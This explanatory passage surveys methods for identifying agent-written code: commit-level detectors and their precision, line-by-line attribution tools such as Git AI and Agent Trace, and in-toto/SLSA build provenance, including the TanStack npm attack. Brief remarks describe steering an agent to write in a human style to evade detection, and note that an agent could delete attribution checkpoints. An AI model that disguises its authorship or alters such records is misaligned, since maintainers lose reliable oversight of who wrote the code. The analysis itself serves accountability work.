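*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on individual commits. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 repositories over three periods, two of them before coding agents were common. The main test used 2.7 million commits from June 2025 to August 2026, 5.9% of them made by agents. Nearly all the agent commits came from Claude Code or Copilot, with a few from Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules.

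The group labelled a commit as an agent's if the author was a known agent account or the message had Claude's co-author trailer. They then deleted lines that credited an agent and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They also kept training and test repositories separate, because a detector could otherwise score well by linking the vocabulary of a project that uses Claude heavily to agent commits, without learning features that apply to agents in general.

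The best detector on the full test set counted words in the commit message and the changed code, giving more weight to words that few commits contain. Another detector used 32 measurements, such as message length and the mix of file types.

| Evidence | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in message and code | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| Words in message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
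| Words in code only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |
| 32 measurements | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |

As with AgenTag, adding the code to the text barely improved detection. Using a large language model also made little difference. On a sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol reached an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 examples, compared with 0.799 for the detector that counts words.

### What a precision of 0.332 means for 100,000 commits

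An AUC of 0.859 sounds good, and a precision of 0.332 sounds poor, but they describe the same detector. In 100,000 commits with the same share of agent work, agents would have made 5,900 and people 94,100. The detector finds 49.7% of the agents' commits, or about 2,930. Since these are only 33.2% of its flags, it must flag about 8,830 commits in total, and about 5,900 of them are human. (It is a coincidence that this matches the number of agent commits.)

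| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 2,930 | 2,970 | 5,900 |
| Human commits | 5,900 | 88,200 | 94,100 |
| Total | 8,830 | 91,170 | 100,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only 6.3% of human commits, but human commits are 16 times as common as agent commits, so false alarms outnumber correct flags two to one. It classifies 91% of commits correctly, which is worse than the 94% it would get by never flagging anything.

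The share of the detector's flags that are correct also depends on how many of the commits agents made. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, 89% of its flags would be correct if agents had made half the commits, but only 7% if they had made 1%.

### Commits of similar size

Much of the detectors' success came from commit message length. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. A model that used only the message's word count and the number of lines and files changed reached an AUC of 0.789, almost as high as that of the detector with 32 measurements.

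Horikawa and colleagues compared agent and human commits from the same repository, month and programming language, with messages and changes of roughly the same size. On these matched commits, the AUC for detecting Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600 with the word-based detector and from 0.786 to 0.543 with the measurement-based one. Copilot remained easier to recognise, with AUCs of 0.737 and 0.692 respectively. When the word-based detector was given only the code, its AUC was 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot, close to guessing.

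The word-based detector did not use co-author trailers of any kind or Copilot's "Initial plan" lines. When the group restored both, its AUC for Copilot on the size-matched commits rose from 0.737 to 0.907. Neither clue has to name an agent. About 85% of the sampled Copilot messages had a co-author trailer, perhaps often because Copilot credits the requester, compared with only 6% of the human messages. Ghaleb removed such trailers but kept "Initial plan" as typical of the agent, although GitHub could change that behavior in one update.

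### Unfamiliar agents and later months

A detector in everyday use would meet agents that were not in its training data. To simulate this, Horikawa and colleagues left out one agent at a time, along with every repository where it appeared. They then tested the detector on that agent's commits:

| Agent left out | AUC, 32 measurements | AUC, words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| Copilot | 0.706 | 0.630 |
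| Cursor | 0.898 | 0.739 |
| Devin | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| Jules | 0.921 | 0.835 |

The word-based detector had outperformed the others on agents in its training data, but when Claude Code was left out of that data, it could barely distinguish Claude Code's commits from human ones. The high scores for the last three agents are weaker evidence than they appear. Devin, for instance, had only 75 commits in the test, and a detector trained mostly on Claude Code may have learned only to flag long messages.

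Choosing a threshold was even harder. With a threshold set using the other agents, the measurement-based detector caught about 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, or roughly 700 of 141,034.

Performance also changed over time. A detector trained only on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot that July. Its AUC fell to 0.61 by May 2026 and was back at 0.78 by August, without any retraining. The share of Copilot messages with an "Initial plan" line, which a squash merge can carry over, also dropped from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April, then recovered. The detector was probably recognising a merge format as well as an agent, so using it to track Copilot's activity could have shown a false decline.

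For Claude Code, the same detector's AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78, but at a fixed threshold it detected at most 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any later month. Its precision rose from 0.028 to 0.320 over the period, mainly because Claude Code's share of all commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. Training on data up to July 2026 raised the recall for August from 7.5% to 18.5%.

Human commit messages have also become longer since 2020, and detectors separated agents' commits from human commits of 2023 and 2024 more easily than from current ones. People may be writing longer messages, or the "human" group may now include more unmarked agent work.

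### Why 0.96 and 0.332 are not comparable

AgenTag's 0.96 is not directly comparable with Horikawa and colleagues' 0.332. AgenTag got that score by choosing among five agents for pull requests that were all by agents, so it had no human work to flag by mistake. It scored 0.89 at telling agents from people.

Even that number came from an easier test, in which half of the pull requests were by agents, instead of 5.9%. A pull request also contains more text than a single commit, including a description and often several commit messages. In AgenTag's main tests, pull requests from the same repository could also appear in both the training and test data.

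Weighted F1 can also hide low precision. The word-based detector in the 100,000-commit example has a weighted F1 of 0.919 because it classifies human commits well and they make up most of the sample, but its F1 for agent commits alone is about 0.40. The studies roughly agree when compared on more similar terms. Horikawa and colleagues reached a weighted F1 of up to 0.780 on a balanced sample of commits, and they give AgenTag's score from commit messages alone as 0.769.

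### When "human" only means unmarked

Both studies took their human examples from changes that nobody had identified as an agent's. Ghaleb searched the 6,618 "human" pull requests and found explicit signs of AI in 334 (5.0%). In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) checked a sample of 200 from the same dataset and estimated that 5.5% showed signs of AI authorship that the dataset had missed and 21% came from automation bots such as Dependabot. A detector trained on these examples could learn to treat a bot's standard text as human writing. Rahman and colleagues also audited 325 pull requests labelled as agents' and judged 6.2% to be people's work.

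Horikawa and colleagues filtered out bots, but their "human" commits are those without a recognised sign of AI. They left Codex out of the study because their rules couldn't identify its commits, so any unmarked Codex commits in these repositories would have counted as human.

These errors can make a detector look worse than it is, because researchers count a false alarm when it correctly flags an unmarked agent commit. *Imperfect gold standard gene sets yield inaccurate evaluation* describes the same problem in genetics and explains that measured precision is always too low when the positive labels are correct but incomplete. If a fifth of the 5,900 false alarms were really unmarked agent commits, the true precision would be 47% instead of 33%. The recall would be unknown, because nobody could say how many other unmarked agent commits the detector had missed. *Estimating classification accuracy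 in positive-unlabeled learning* (Ramola, Jain and Radivojac, 2019) found that, in biomedical data, accuracy estimates based on such labels can be "wildly inaccurate".

The detectors may also look better in tests than they are, because a masked commit usually still has a message that the agent wrote. If a developer lets an agent edit the files but writes the commit message herself, the detector loses its best evidence. It has only the code, which was close to useless on its own for commits of similar size. Conversely, if she writes the code and asks an agent for the message, the detector might flag her work. Neither study tested commits like these, which may be a large part of the unmarked work that people most want to find.

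### Uses for a detector's scores

The measurement-based detector's scores can help reviewers decide which commits to check first. If they checked only the highest-scoring 1%, about 31.6% of those would be agents' commits, compared with 5.9% of commits chosen at random. They would still miss about 95% of the agents' commits. Reading a commit might not settle who wrote it, so they would need other evidence, such as a session log or a statement from the contributor.

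Researchers can also use a classifier's scores to find mislabelled pull requests in a dataset. Of the pull requests labelled "human" that AgenTag rated more than 90% likely to be an agent's, 39.1% contained an agent marker that had been withheld from AgenTag.

Scores can also help to estimate how much of a large body of code came from AI, without deciding about any particular commit. Let *d* be the share of commits flagged, *t* the detector's recall and *f* the share of human commits it wrongly flags. The share made by AI is then:

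*p* = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used this correction to estimate that AI wrote 30.1% of new Python functions by US contributors in late 2024. Its detector used only code and had an AUC of 0.964, measured on functions that language models had written for the purpose. Code in real commits is harder to classify, partly because people and agents may both have edited it.

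The correction is accurate only if the error rates are. In the 100,000-commit example, *d* is 8.8%, *t* is 49.7% and *f* is 6.3%, which gives the correct 5.9%. If *f* were 5%, the result would be 8.6%, and if it were 7.5%, 3.2%. Since these rates vary between agents and from month to month, an estimate needs recent test data from similar projects.

A detector's score is not enough evidence to reject a contribution or accuse somebody of hiding an agent. At a precision of 0.332, about two of every three accusations would be false. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request with no agent marker that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines to an open-source media player. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. A high detector score would not have settled the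 dispute, because a person can also write a large change with a long description.

Detection is also easy to evade. Ghaleb notes that a developer could tell an agent, in a file such as `CLAUDE.md`, to write in a plain, human style. If maintainers need to know which commits came from agents, Horikawa and colleagues advise them to require disclosure, for example with an automated test that rejects commits without the right trailer.

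## Line-by-line records of agent edits

Trailers and author names apply to whole commits, so they can't distinguish an agent's lines from a person's in the same commit. Git's `git blame` command has the same limit because it labels each line of a file with the last commit that changed it and that commit's author. On Maya's branch, it lists Maya as the author of all 40 lines. If the agent had committed under its own name, `git blame` would have correctly credited it with 35 lines and Maya with 5, but only because she made her corrections in a separate commit.

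Participants in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, found it hard to tell AI-generated code from their own. One called it "annoying" when an agent's new code got mixed in with their own uncommitted code, because the two were hard to separate later. A reliable line-by-line record therefore has to begin when the agent edits the file.

### Recording an edit as it happens

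Many agents can run another program before and after they use a tool. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, uses these agent hooks to follow each edit. Git AI's announcement of version 1.0 describes the steps:

1. Before the agent edits a file, Git AI saves a checkpoint, a small local snapshot, and attributes any changes since the previous checkpoint to a human.
2. The agent changes the file.
3. Git AI compares the file with the checkpoint and marks the lines that differ as the agent's.
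4. When somebody commits, Git AI reduces the checkpoints to a list of line numbers for each session.

Suppose the agent's code is on lines 101 to 140 of `dates.py`, and Maya rewrites lines 120 to 124 before anyone commits. Git receives a single snapshot with 40 new lines. The checkpoints separate her lines from the agent's, so the list attributes only lines 101 to 119 and 125 to 140 to the agent.

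The method records who put text into a file, which isn't always who wrote it. If a developer pastes in a function from a chatbot in their browser, the method attributes it to the developer. Git AI doesn't try to recognise such code, and its makers call detection "an anti-pattern".

### Agent Trace

If each tool stores its line records in its own way, a team that uses several agents can't easily combine them. In January 2026 the maker of the Cursor code editor proposed a common format, Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026). It published version 0.1.0 as a request for comments. This invented record describes the agent's first commit on Maya's branch, with the identifiers shortened:

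```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "550e8400-...",
  "timestamp": "2026-05-28T20:26:40Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "c83d10..." },
  "tool": { "name": "example-agent", "version": "2.1" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "dates.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "<address of the conversation>",
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "example/model-4"
      },
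      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 101,
        "end_line": 140,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:9f2e8a1b"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

`version` is the specification version, `id` uniquely identifies the record, and `timestamp` is when the tool created the record. `vcs` identifies the version control system and the commit, and `tool` names the program that produced the record. Each entry under `files` has a path and a list of the conversations that contributed to that file.

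A conversation can have a `url` for looking it up and a `related` list of links to its session or prompts. Its `contributor` has the type `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`, and may include a model. The `ranges` give the line numbers. A range can name a different contributor from the rest of the conversation, for example when one agent hands over to another. An optional `metadata` field, not shown here, holds any other data a tool's maker wants to add, such as a confidence score.

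The specification requires only `version`, `id`, `timestamp` and `files` at the top level. A valid record can therefore omit the commit, as the specification's minimal example does. This is a weakness because line numbers refer to the file as it stood at that commit. The schema that programs use to check records also mistakenly accepts only two-part version numbers, such as 1.0, so a strict checker would reject the specification's own examples, which use "0.1.0".

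No standard field identifies a person. The record above shows which lines the agent wrote and which model it used, but a reader would have to open the conversation to find out who asked for those lines.

Cursor says the format isn't meant to track legal ownership or copyright, trace the training data behind an output, judge code quality, or require a particular interface. The format also leaves storage to each tool, so two tools that use it could be unable to find each other's records. *agentdiff 0.1.25*, an open-source tool, loads its traces from a reference inside the Git repository. According to bluequbits' *Inside Cursor's Agent Traces* (2026), Cursor's editor logs AI-written code in a database on the developer's disk, outside the repository.

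To look up a line, a program uses `git blame` to find the last commit that changed it, then searches that commit's record for the line's original number. On Maya's branch, 35 lines lead to the record above and 5 lead to her second commit. A tool could label those 5 lines `human`, or `mixed` because she edited the agent's output. The specification defines `mixed` as human-edited AI output or AI-edited human code, but sets no minimum size for the edit.

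After a squash merge, all 40 lines trace to the new commit, which has no record unless a tool creates one. Cursor expected tools to try different ways of handling rebases and merges, and thought the results might influence the specification, which was still at version 0.1.0 in late November 2026.

### Git AI and Git notes

Git AI stores its line records in Git notes. A note is text that belongs to a commit but sits outside it, so Git can add, change or remove the note without changing the commit or its hash. After a squash merge, the note for Maya's fix might look like this:

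```
dates.py
  session_1 101-119,125-140
---
{ agent, model, human author, link to the session }
```

Anyone who has fetched the notes can read them with `git log --show-notes=ai`, even without Git AI installed. Git AI's own blame command runs `git blame`, looks up the note for each commit in the result, and replaces the human author's name with the agent's on each line the note lists.

Because notes are separate from commits, they can get lost when Git rewrites history. According to Git's *notes.adoc*, Git copies notes to rewritten commits only if the user configures it to. If the new commit already has a note, Git by default joins the two texts. That could leave the range 101–140 in Maya's squashed note, which would credit the agent with the 5 lines she rewrote.

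Git AI therefore rewrites the notes itself, usually within a tenth of a second of the operation:

| Git operation | What Git AI does |
|---|---|
| Rebase | Goes through the new commits in order and matches their lines to agent lines on the old branch |
| Squash | Merges the records of all the squashed commits into one |
| Cherry-pick, which copies a commit to another branch | Finds the agent's lines in the original and copies their attribution |

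Early versions of Git AI wrapped the `git` command, so the tool ran whenever a developer used Git. Aidan Cunniffe, one of the tool's two founders, explains in *Git AI Everywhere* that this could slow Git down, and that version 1.2 moved the work to a background process.

If Maya squashes the branch on her laptop, Git AI should attribute 35 lines to the agent and 5 to her. If she uses GitHub's merge button instead, Git AI can't carry the attribution over by itself, because it doesn't run on GitHub's servers. The team then needs an automated job or Git AI's paid product to do it. Without either, Git AI's blame command would show Maya as the author of all 40 lines.

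Git AI lists three operations it can't track: renaming a file with `git mv`, rewriting history in bulk with `filter-branch` or `filter-repo`, and substituting one object for another with `git replace`. The first is surprising, since moving files is an ordinary part of reorganising a project.

### Human edits to an agent's line

Git AI's *Compatibility and Limitations*, an older support page, gives the rule that a line is attributed to whoever edited it last, whether a developer or an agent. If Maya changes only a cut-off year in one of the agent's lines, from 70 to 50, the line becomes hers although the agent wrote most of it. It goes back to the agent if the agent later adds a comment at the end. The project's README, *git-ai*, shows a commit summary with 6% human, 2% mixed and 92% AI lines, so newer versions have at least some way to count shared work.

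*Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a tool that uses a similarity threshold to decide whether an agent keeps credit for a block that has been changed. The tool compares the block's old and new versions using BLEU, a machine-translation measure that counts matching words and short sequences of words. If the score is above 0.75, the agent keeps the credit. This should prevent a developer who only tidies up a block from being recorded as its author.

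Attribution depends on the size of the block as well as the edit. With the standard BLEU formula, changing one word in the middle of a 10-word block gives a score of about 0.66, so the block is attributed to Maya. The same change in a 40-word block gives about 0.93, so the block stays attributed to the agent. BLEU also doesn't weight words by importance, so changing the cut-off year could fix the whole bug and still count as a minor edit.

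### Moved and reformatted code

A formatter is a program that adjusts spacing and line breaks to a standard style. If Maya runs one over the whole file and commits the result, `git blame` can list her as the author of lines she never read. Git AI's older support page listed formatting as a case the tool got wrong, but according to its current documentation, formatting no longer reassigns lines to a human.

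Agent Trace has an optional `content_hash` for locating moved code. A tool can search the same file or other files for text with the same hash, but this works only if the text is identical. When Maya rewrites 5 of lines 101–140, the hash for the whole range stops matching, even though the other 35 lines are unchanged. Running a formatter could have the same effect.

According to Git AI's version 1.0 announcement, AI code keeps its attribution when a developer pastes it elsewhere in the project, but an older support page lists this as unsupported. That page also lists undo and tab completions (short suggestions that a developer accepts with the Tab key) as untracked. The current table of capabilities has no row for pasted code, undo or tab completions.

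### Edits through shell commands

An agent can change files without using its editing tool, for example by running a command that replaces a word throughout the project. Tools that follow Agent Trace should still attribute these changes to the agent, but they can choose how to do so. One suggested method is to compare the files before and after the command. Git AI also monitors shell commands, so if an agent runs a program that generates a database script, Git AI can link the script to that command.

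Git AI may miss new files if the agent isn't working from the repository's top folder. If an agent edits several repositories, it can attribute the changes only when each command runs inside the repository it changes. More generally, comparing snapshots also picks up any other changes made between them. If Maya saved a change to the same file while a slow command was running, a simple comparison would credit her change to the agent.

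### Notes that never reach the code host

By default, Git pushes and fetches branches without their notes. A developer in *Git Commit Notes (fetching/pushing)* (2023), a thread on Git's mailing list, tried to fix this by adding notes to the push settings. Git then pushed only the notes and did not push the developer's branch.

Git AI synchronises notes itself, but its *Changelog* reports that in repositories with around 1,000 commits an hour, developers' updates could collide and some notes never arrived. Its makers added an optional server that stores the records outside Git.

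A colleague who commits an agent's work from a computer without Git AI creates no note. Git AI can fill some of these gaps by recognising the email addresses of known cloud agents, but otherwise its blame command shows the commit's author. An agent's code can therefore look exactly like human work when the note is missing, as it can when a commit trailer is missing.

### Upkeep after the move to OpenAI

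Git AI depends on other companies' agents, which can change without warning. According to its changelog, Copilot's command-line agent and Codex's desktop app renamed their tools, and Cursor added a new one. Each time, Git AI silently stopped tracking some of the agent's edits until its makers noticed. A team watching its share of AI-written code could have mistaken this for developers using the agent less.

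The tool therefore needs constant maintenance, much of which Git AI's founders did. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired them in September to join its Codex team and build tools that measure what companies get for their spending on agents. Git AI's website now describes the project as part of OpenAI. In early December, Git AI still offered the command-line tool free and open source, alongside its paid platform.

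Git AI's existing code should remain open whatever OpenAI decides, because the README gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. Outsiders could continue the project, though they would have to keep it working with more than a dozen agents. Teams also use Git AI to compare Codex with Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot, so OpenAI now controls a tool that measures its competitors. Nothing suggests that it has favoured Codex. But if the integration for a rival agent broke and was not fixed, that agent would appear to write less code than it did, and customers might not notice.

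### No independent test of accuracy

Nobody seems to have published an independent accuracy test of Git AI, Tracybot or any tool that writes Agent Trace records. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* answers the question "How accurate is Git AI?" without giving an error rate. It says that agents report which lines they wrote and that Git AI never uses heuristics to detect AI code.

That is a good reason to trust the first step more than a detector's guess, but later steps require more judgement. When a developer reorders or alters lines while resolving a rebase conflict, Git AI tries to match them to their original author, which requires a rule for how similar two pieces of code must be. Git AI's makers test this part by running random sequences of rewrites, which helps them find mistakes but doesn't measure how many remain.

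Albu and colleagues asked 24 people to judge screenshots of five attribution scenarios. In four of them, more than 83% agreed with Tracybot's result. This suggests that the 0.75 threshold often matches the intuitions of developers, at least those early in their careers, since 19 of the 24 had at most two years of professional experience. None of the participants used Tracybot, and the study doesn't show how often it would identify the right lines in a real project. Participants also found a choice between "human" and "agent" too simple for code that a developer had modified, and asked for layers of authorship.

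A proper test would need code whose origin is known from an independent record, such as a screen recording. The testers would then put the code through ordinary merges, renames and formatting, and count the lines attributed to the wrong author.

### Who can change the records

A commit's signature doesn't cover its notes. Anyone who can push notes to the repository could credit Maya's 5 lines to the agent, or the agent's 35 to Maya, without invalidating the signatures on her commits. Git keeps earlier versions of the notes, so a careless edit leaves evidence, but anyone with permission to overwrite the notes' history can remove that evidence.

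The records are even easier to change before a commit exists. Git AI keeps its checkpoints in the `.git/ai` folder on the developer's computer, where Maya or an agent running commands with her permissions can delete them. Agent Trace has no standard field for a signature, and the Murmur3 hashes in its examples wouldn't reveal tampering, because anyone who changes the code can calculate a new hash. Other tools sign their session records so that later changes can be detected.

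Git AI stores sessions, including the prompts, outside the repository, either on the developer's computer or on a server that the company or Git AI runs. Its paid platform lets only the person who created a session read the raw transcript. Years later, a colleague investigating the date bug might find a note that lists the agent's 35 lines but be unable to open the conversation that produced them.

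## in-toto statements and SLSA build provenance

Trailers, line records and session logs stay with the repository, the code host or the agent's maker. Users of Maya's package have only a file that a build service made from her squashed commit, and they need a way to trace it to that commit. Package registries such as npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python code, now publish signed attestations for this purpose. The attestations use a format from in-toto, an open framework for verifiable claims about how software is made.

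### Checking who performed each step

The idea behind in-toto predates coding agents. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) argued in *in-toto* that existing security measures each protected only one step, such as committing or downloading. Attackers who broke into the website of Linux Mint, a version of Linux, sent users to a modified copy of the system. Every package in the copy was signed, and the checksums on the site did not match the modified file, but nothing required anyone to check.

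With in-toto, a project's owner signs a layout that lists the expected steps and the keys that may sign for each one. The person or automated service that performs a step signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output files. Before installing the software, the user's computer checks that a permitted key signed each record and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next. After examining 30 past attacks, in-toto's developers estimated that its three deployments could have addressed between 83% and 100% of them.

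Maya's project could have a layout with two steps, a commit signed with her key and a build signed with the build service's key. This would expose a package that the build service never produced, or code that somebody changed between the commit and the build. Like any signature check, it wouldn't expose an agent that committed with Maya's key. If the agent had its own key, the project could list that key in the layout and require a second signature from a person.

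### The parts of an attestation

A layout is optional, and most users of in-toto today meet only single attestations. Each has a statement inside a signed envelope:

| Part | Content | For Maya's package |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the artifact, usually with a name | The package file |
| Predicate type | Identifier for the kind of claim | SLSA build provenance |
| Predicate | Details of the claim | Builder, source and parameters |
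| Envelope | The encoded statement, its format and one or more signatures | Signed by the release job |

Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a program matches an attestation to an artifact purely by the artifact's hash, or digest, so a package file still matches after being renamed but not after a single byte changes. An attestation's subject can have hashes from several algorithms, and one match is enough, so a verifier that still accepts an outdated algorithm is only as secure as that algorithm. The subject can also be a Git commit, which lets the same format describe source code.

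The predicate type determines how a program should read the rest of the statement. Two attestations might have the same subject and signer, but one could cover a package's build and the other a scan for known vulnerabilities. Developers can define new types, and some have done so for agent sessions. According to in-toto, the signature covers both the statement and the label for its format, so an attacker can't reuse a signature from one kind of document on another.

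To verify the attestation, a program first checks that the signature is valid and comes from a trusted signer. It then computes the package's hash, compares it with the subject, and compares the predicate with the expected values. SLSA requires users to accept only particular pairs of signer and builder. GitHub may sign for its own builders, for example, but not for Google's. Otherwise, a program that trusted Maya as a signer could accept her false statement that Google's build service had made her package.

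### Signing a build with Sigstore

Sigstore, which Maya could use to sign a commit, can also sign attestations for automated builds. Instead of a person logging in, the build platform issues an identity token to the job. As with a commit, the key is used once and the certificate lasts ten minutes. According to Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*, the project's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks that the token came from the build platform and that the signing program has the private key. Fulcio also adds each certificate to its own public log, which is separate from Rekor, the log that holds the signatures.

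A verifier also has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *OIDC Verification Cheat Sheet* shows that for GitHub Actions, the signer is identified by the address of a workflow, a file of build instructions in a particular repository. The signer of Maya's package is therefore `release.yml` on the main branch, not Maya or the agent. The certificate can also include the source commit's hash, the event that triggered the build and a link to the run, but Debian's copy of Fulcio's documentation lists no field for the code's author.

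According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio accepts a valid token as sufficient proof of identity, so anyone who steals one can get a genuine certificate. The certificate appears in the public log, where the project's owners could find it, but Fulcio doesn't monitor the log for them.

### The provenance record for Maya's fix

SLSA defines a predicate type for build provenance, which describes how a build platform produced an artifact. This invented record for Maya's package follows the layout of a real one in DeHamer's *feat* (2023), a change to npm's publishing tool. Descriptions in angle brackets replace the web addresses, and the hashes are shortened.

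```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto statement, version 1>",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "exampledates-2.4.1.whl",
    "digest": { "sha256": "5d41c0..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "<SLSA build provenance, version 1>",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "<GitHub Actions workflow>",
      "externalParameters": {
        "workflow": {
          "repository": "<Maya's project>",
          "ref": "refs/heads/main",
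          "path": ".github/workflows/release.yml"
        }
      },
      "internalParameters": {
        "github": {
          "event_name": "workflow_dispatch",
          "actor_id": "4071182"
        }
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "<Maya's project, main branch>",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "e5b7a2..." }
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "<GitHub-hosted runner>" },
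      "metadata": { "invocationId": "<address of this run>" }
    }
  }
}
```

The external parameters are the inputs that a user of the build platform controls. SLSA treats them as untrusted and requires verifiers to check them. The platform sets the internal parameters, which are optional. The source commit appears under `resolvedDependencies` because SLSA models source code as another input that the build fetches.

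| Question | Field |
|---|---|
| Which file did the build produce? | `subject` |
| Which platform built it? | `builder.id` |
| Which source revision did it use? | `resolvedDependencies` |
| Which instructions and settings did it use? | `externalParameters` |
| Whose account started the build? | `actor_id` (optional) |
| Which agent wrote the code? | No standard field |
| What was the prompt? | No standard field |
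| Who requested the change? | No standard field |

In SLSA's definition for GitHub Actions, `actor_id` is the numeric ID of the account that triggered the workflow, so it doesn't identify who wrote the code. If Tom starts the release the day after Maya merges her fix, the record contains Tom's ID. It would likewise contain an agent's ID if the agent's account started a release of code written entirely by people.

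A build platform could add its own field to record the agent. SLSA allows extra fields if they don't change the meaning of the standard ones, and requires programs to ignore any they don't recognise. But the platform would need a source for the information. If it copied `Assisted-by: ExampleAgent 2.1` from the commit message, its signature would show that the line was there when the build ran but wouldn't make the line any more reliable.

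Most users never see the JSON. npm's *Viewing package provenance* explains that a green check mark on a package's page leads to the build environment, the run, the source commit, the build instructions and the public log entry. Users can also run `npm audit signatures` to check installed packages. npm checks that the linked commit still exists and shows an error if the repository has disappeared or become private.

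### Build levels 1 to 3

SLSA grades builds by how hard it would be to falsify their provenance:

| Level | Main requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | Provenance exists, signed or unsigned | Against mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| Build 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs it | Against tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps signing secrets away from them | Against tampering during the build |

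Maya could meet Level 1 with a script on her laptop that writes the record automatically. SLSA calls provenance at this level "trivial to bypass or forge", but the record would still help a colleague rebuild the package from the right commit.

At Level 2, the build must run on a hosted service that generates the provenance. The project still writes the build steps, and the specification lets those steps supply some of the fields, including `resolvedDependencies`, where Maya's record has the commit hash. The platform needs some safeguard against tampering, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it. The aim is to deter people who would face legal or financial trouble if caught.

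Level 3 is designed for build steps that may be hostile. The platform must generate or verify the provenance fields, with a few exceptions such as the package's hash, in a part of the system that those steps can't control. It must also start each build in a fresh environment and prevent builds from affecting one another, even within the same project. SLSA describes this as shifting trust from each developer at Level 2 to the platform at Level 3. A Level 2 project must therefore trust any agent that can edit its release workflow, just as it trusts its developers.

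On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. They then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

A level applies to a single build, not to the software's dependencies. The provenance doesn't include the level, so a user has to look up which level the platform named in `builder.id` meets.

### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. All 84 versions had cryptographically valid provenance, and publishing them took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

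The attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's real release workflow, took the identity token the workflow used for signing, and published the packages with it. Sigstore issued a certificate because the token was genuine. The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and builder, and SLSA acknowledges that they were indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages.

Several reports described the packages as having valid Level 3 attestations. SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but the build platform did not meet Level 3, since npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. An earlier run had planted files in a cache that the release workflow later used, and code from those files could reach the signing token. SLSA argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack, because Level 3 forbids both.

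That is a fair defence of the specification, but it is less help to users, who saw a valid attestation with no field showing the level. SLSA also acknowledges a more basic limit, which better isolation would not remove. Provenance records what happened, but it can't establish whether the producer intended to run that code. A policy that accepted only the expected repository, workflow and builder would have accepted all 84 packages.

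SLSA calls the evidence in the attestations accurate, which seems to overstate its accuracy. The attestations linked to TanStack's main branch, but the malicious code came from the cache, so a user could have followed the link and read every line of the source without finding anything wrong.

The useful evidence of the attack was outside the provenance. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure because one of the project's tests failed after the attackers had the token. Standard SLSA tools don't check whether a run succeeded. In SLSA's view, an alert for packages published from failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. An independent party could also have rebuilt the packages from the same source on separate machines. If the build normally produces identical output, the rebuilt packages would have differed from the malicious ones.

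### Agent-written code in a sound build

TanStack's problem was in its build, not its source code. With agent-written code, the usual worry is instead that the build service will package whatever the agent put in the repository. Level 3 doesn't address this, because the specification limits it to ensuring that "a well-intentioned build runs securely".

If Maya had typed all 40 lines herself, the build provenance would have the same builder, workflow and parameters. The commit's hash would probably differ, but only because of details such as the time or the message wording, and nobody could infer the author from it. The record would also look the same if the agent had misunderstood her request, or if she had merged its work without reading it. Independent rebuilding, which could have exposed the TanStack packages, wouldn't distinguish these cases either, because every rebuilder would start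 from the same 40 lines and get the same package.

Under SLSA's terminology, source is something that people directly wrote or reviewed, and build provenance traces the supply chain no further back. If an agent wrote the code and Tom's account approved it without anyone reviewing it, the commit doesn't fit that definition, but the build platform can't detect this. A separate part of SLSA covers how a source revision was created.

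A company might still be tempted to treat a green check mark as evidence that a person had approved the code. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a rule against this kind of overreach. Each source of evidence gets a fixed list of properties that it is able to establish, and a verifier counts only the properties that are both claimed and on the list:

trusted properties = claimed properties ∩ properties the source can establish

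A build attestation's list of properties might contain the builder, the source revision and the parameters. If a release also requires human approval, the attestation doesn't help meet that requirement, however strong its signature. In Koch's strict version, the verifier rejects evidence that claims a property outside its list. The rule depends on someone writing the lists correctly, and Koch doesn't claim that the system has been proven in production.

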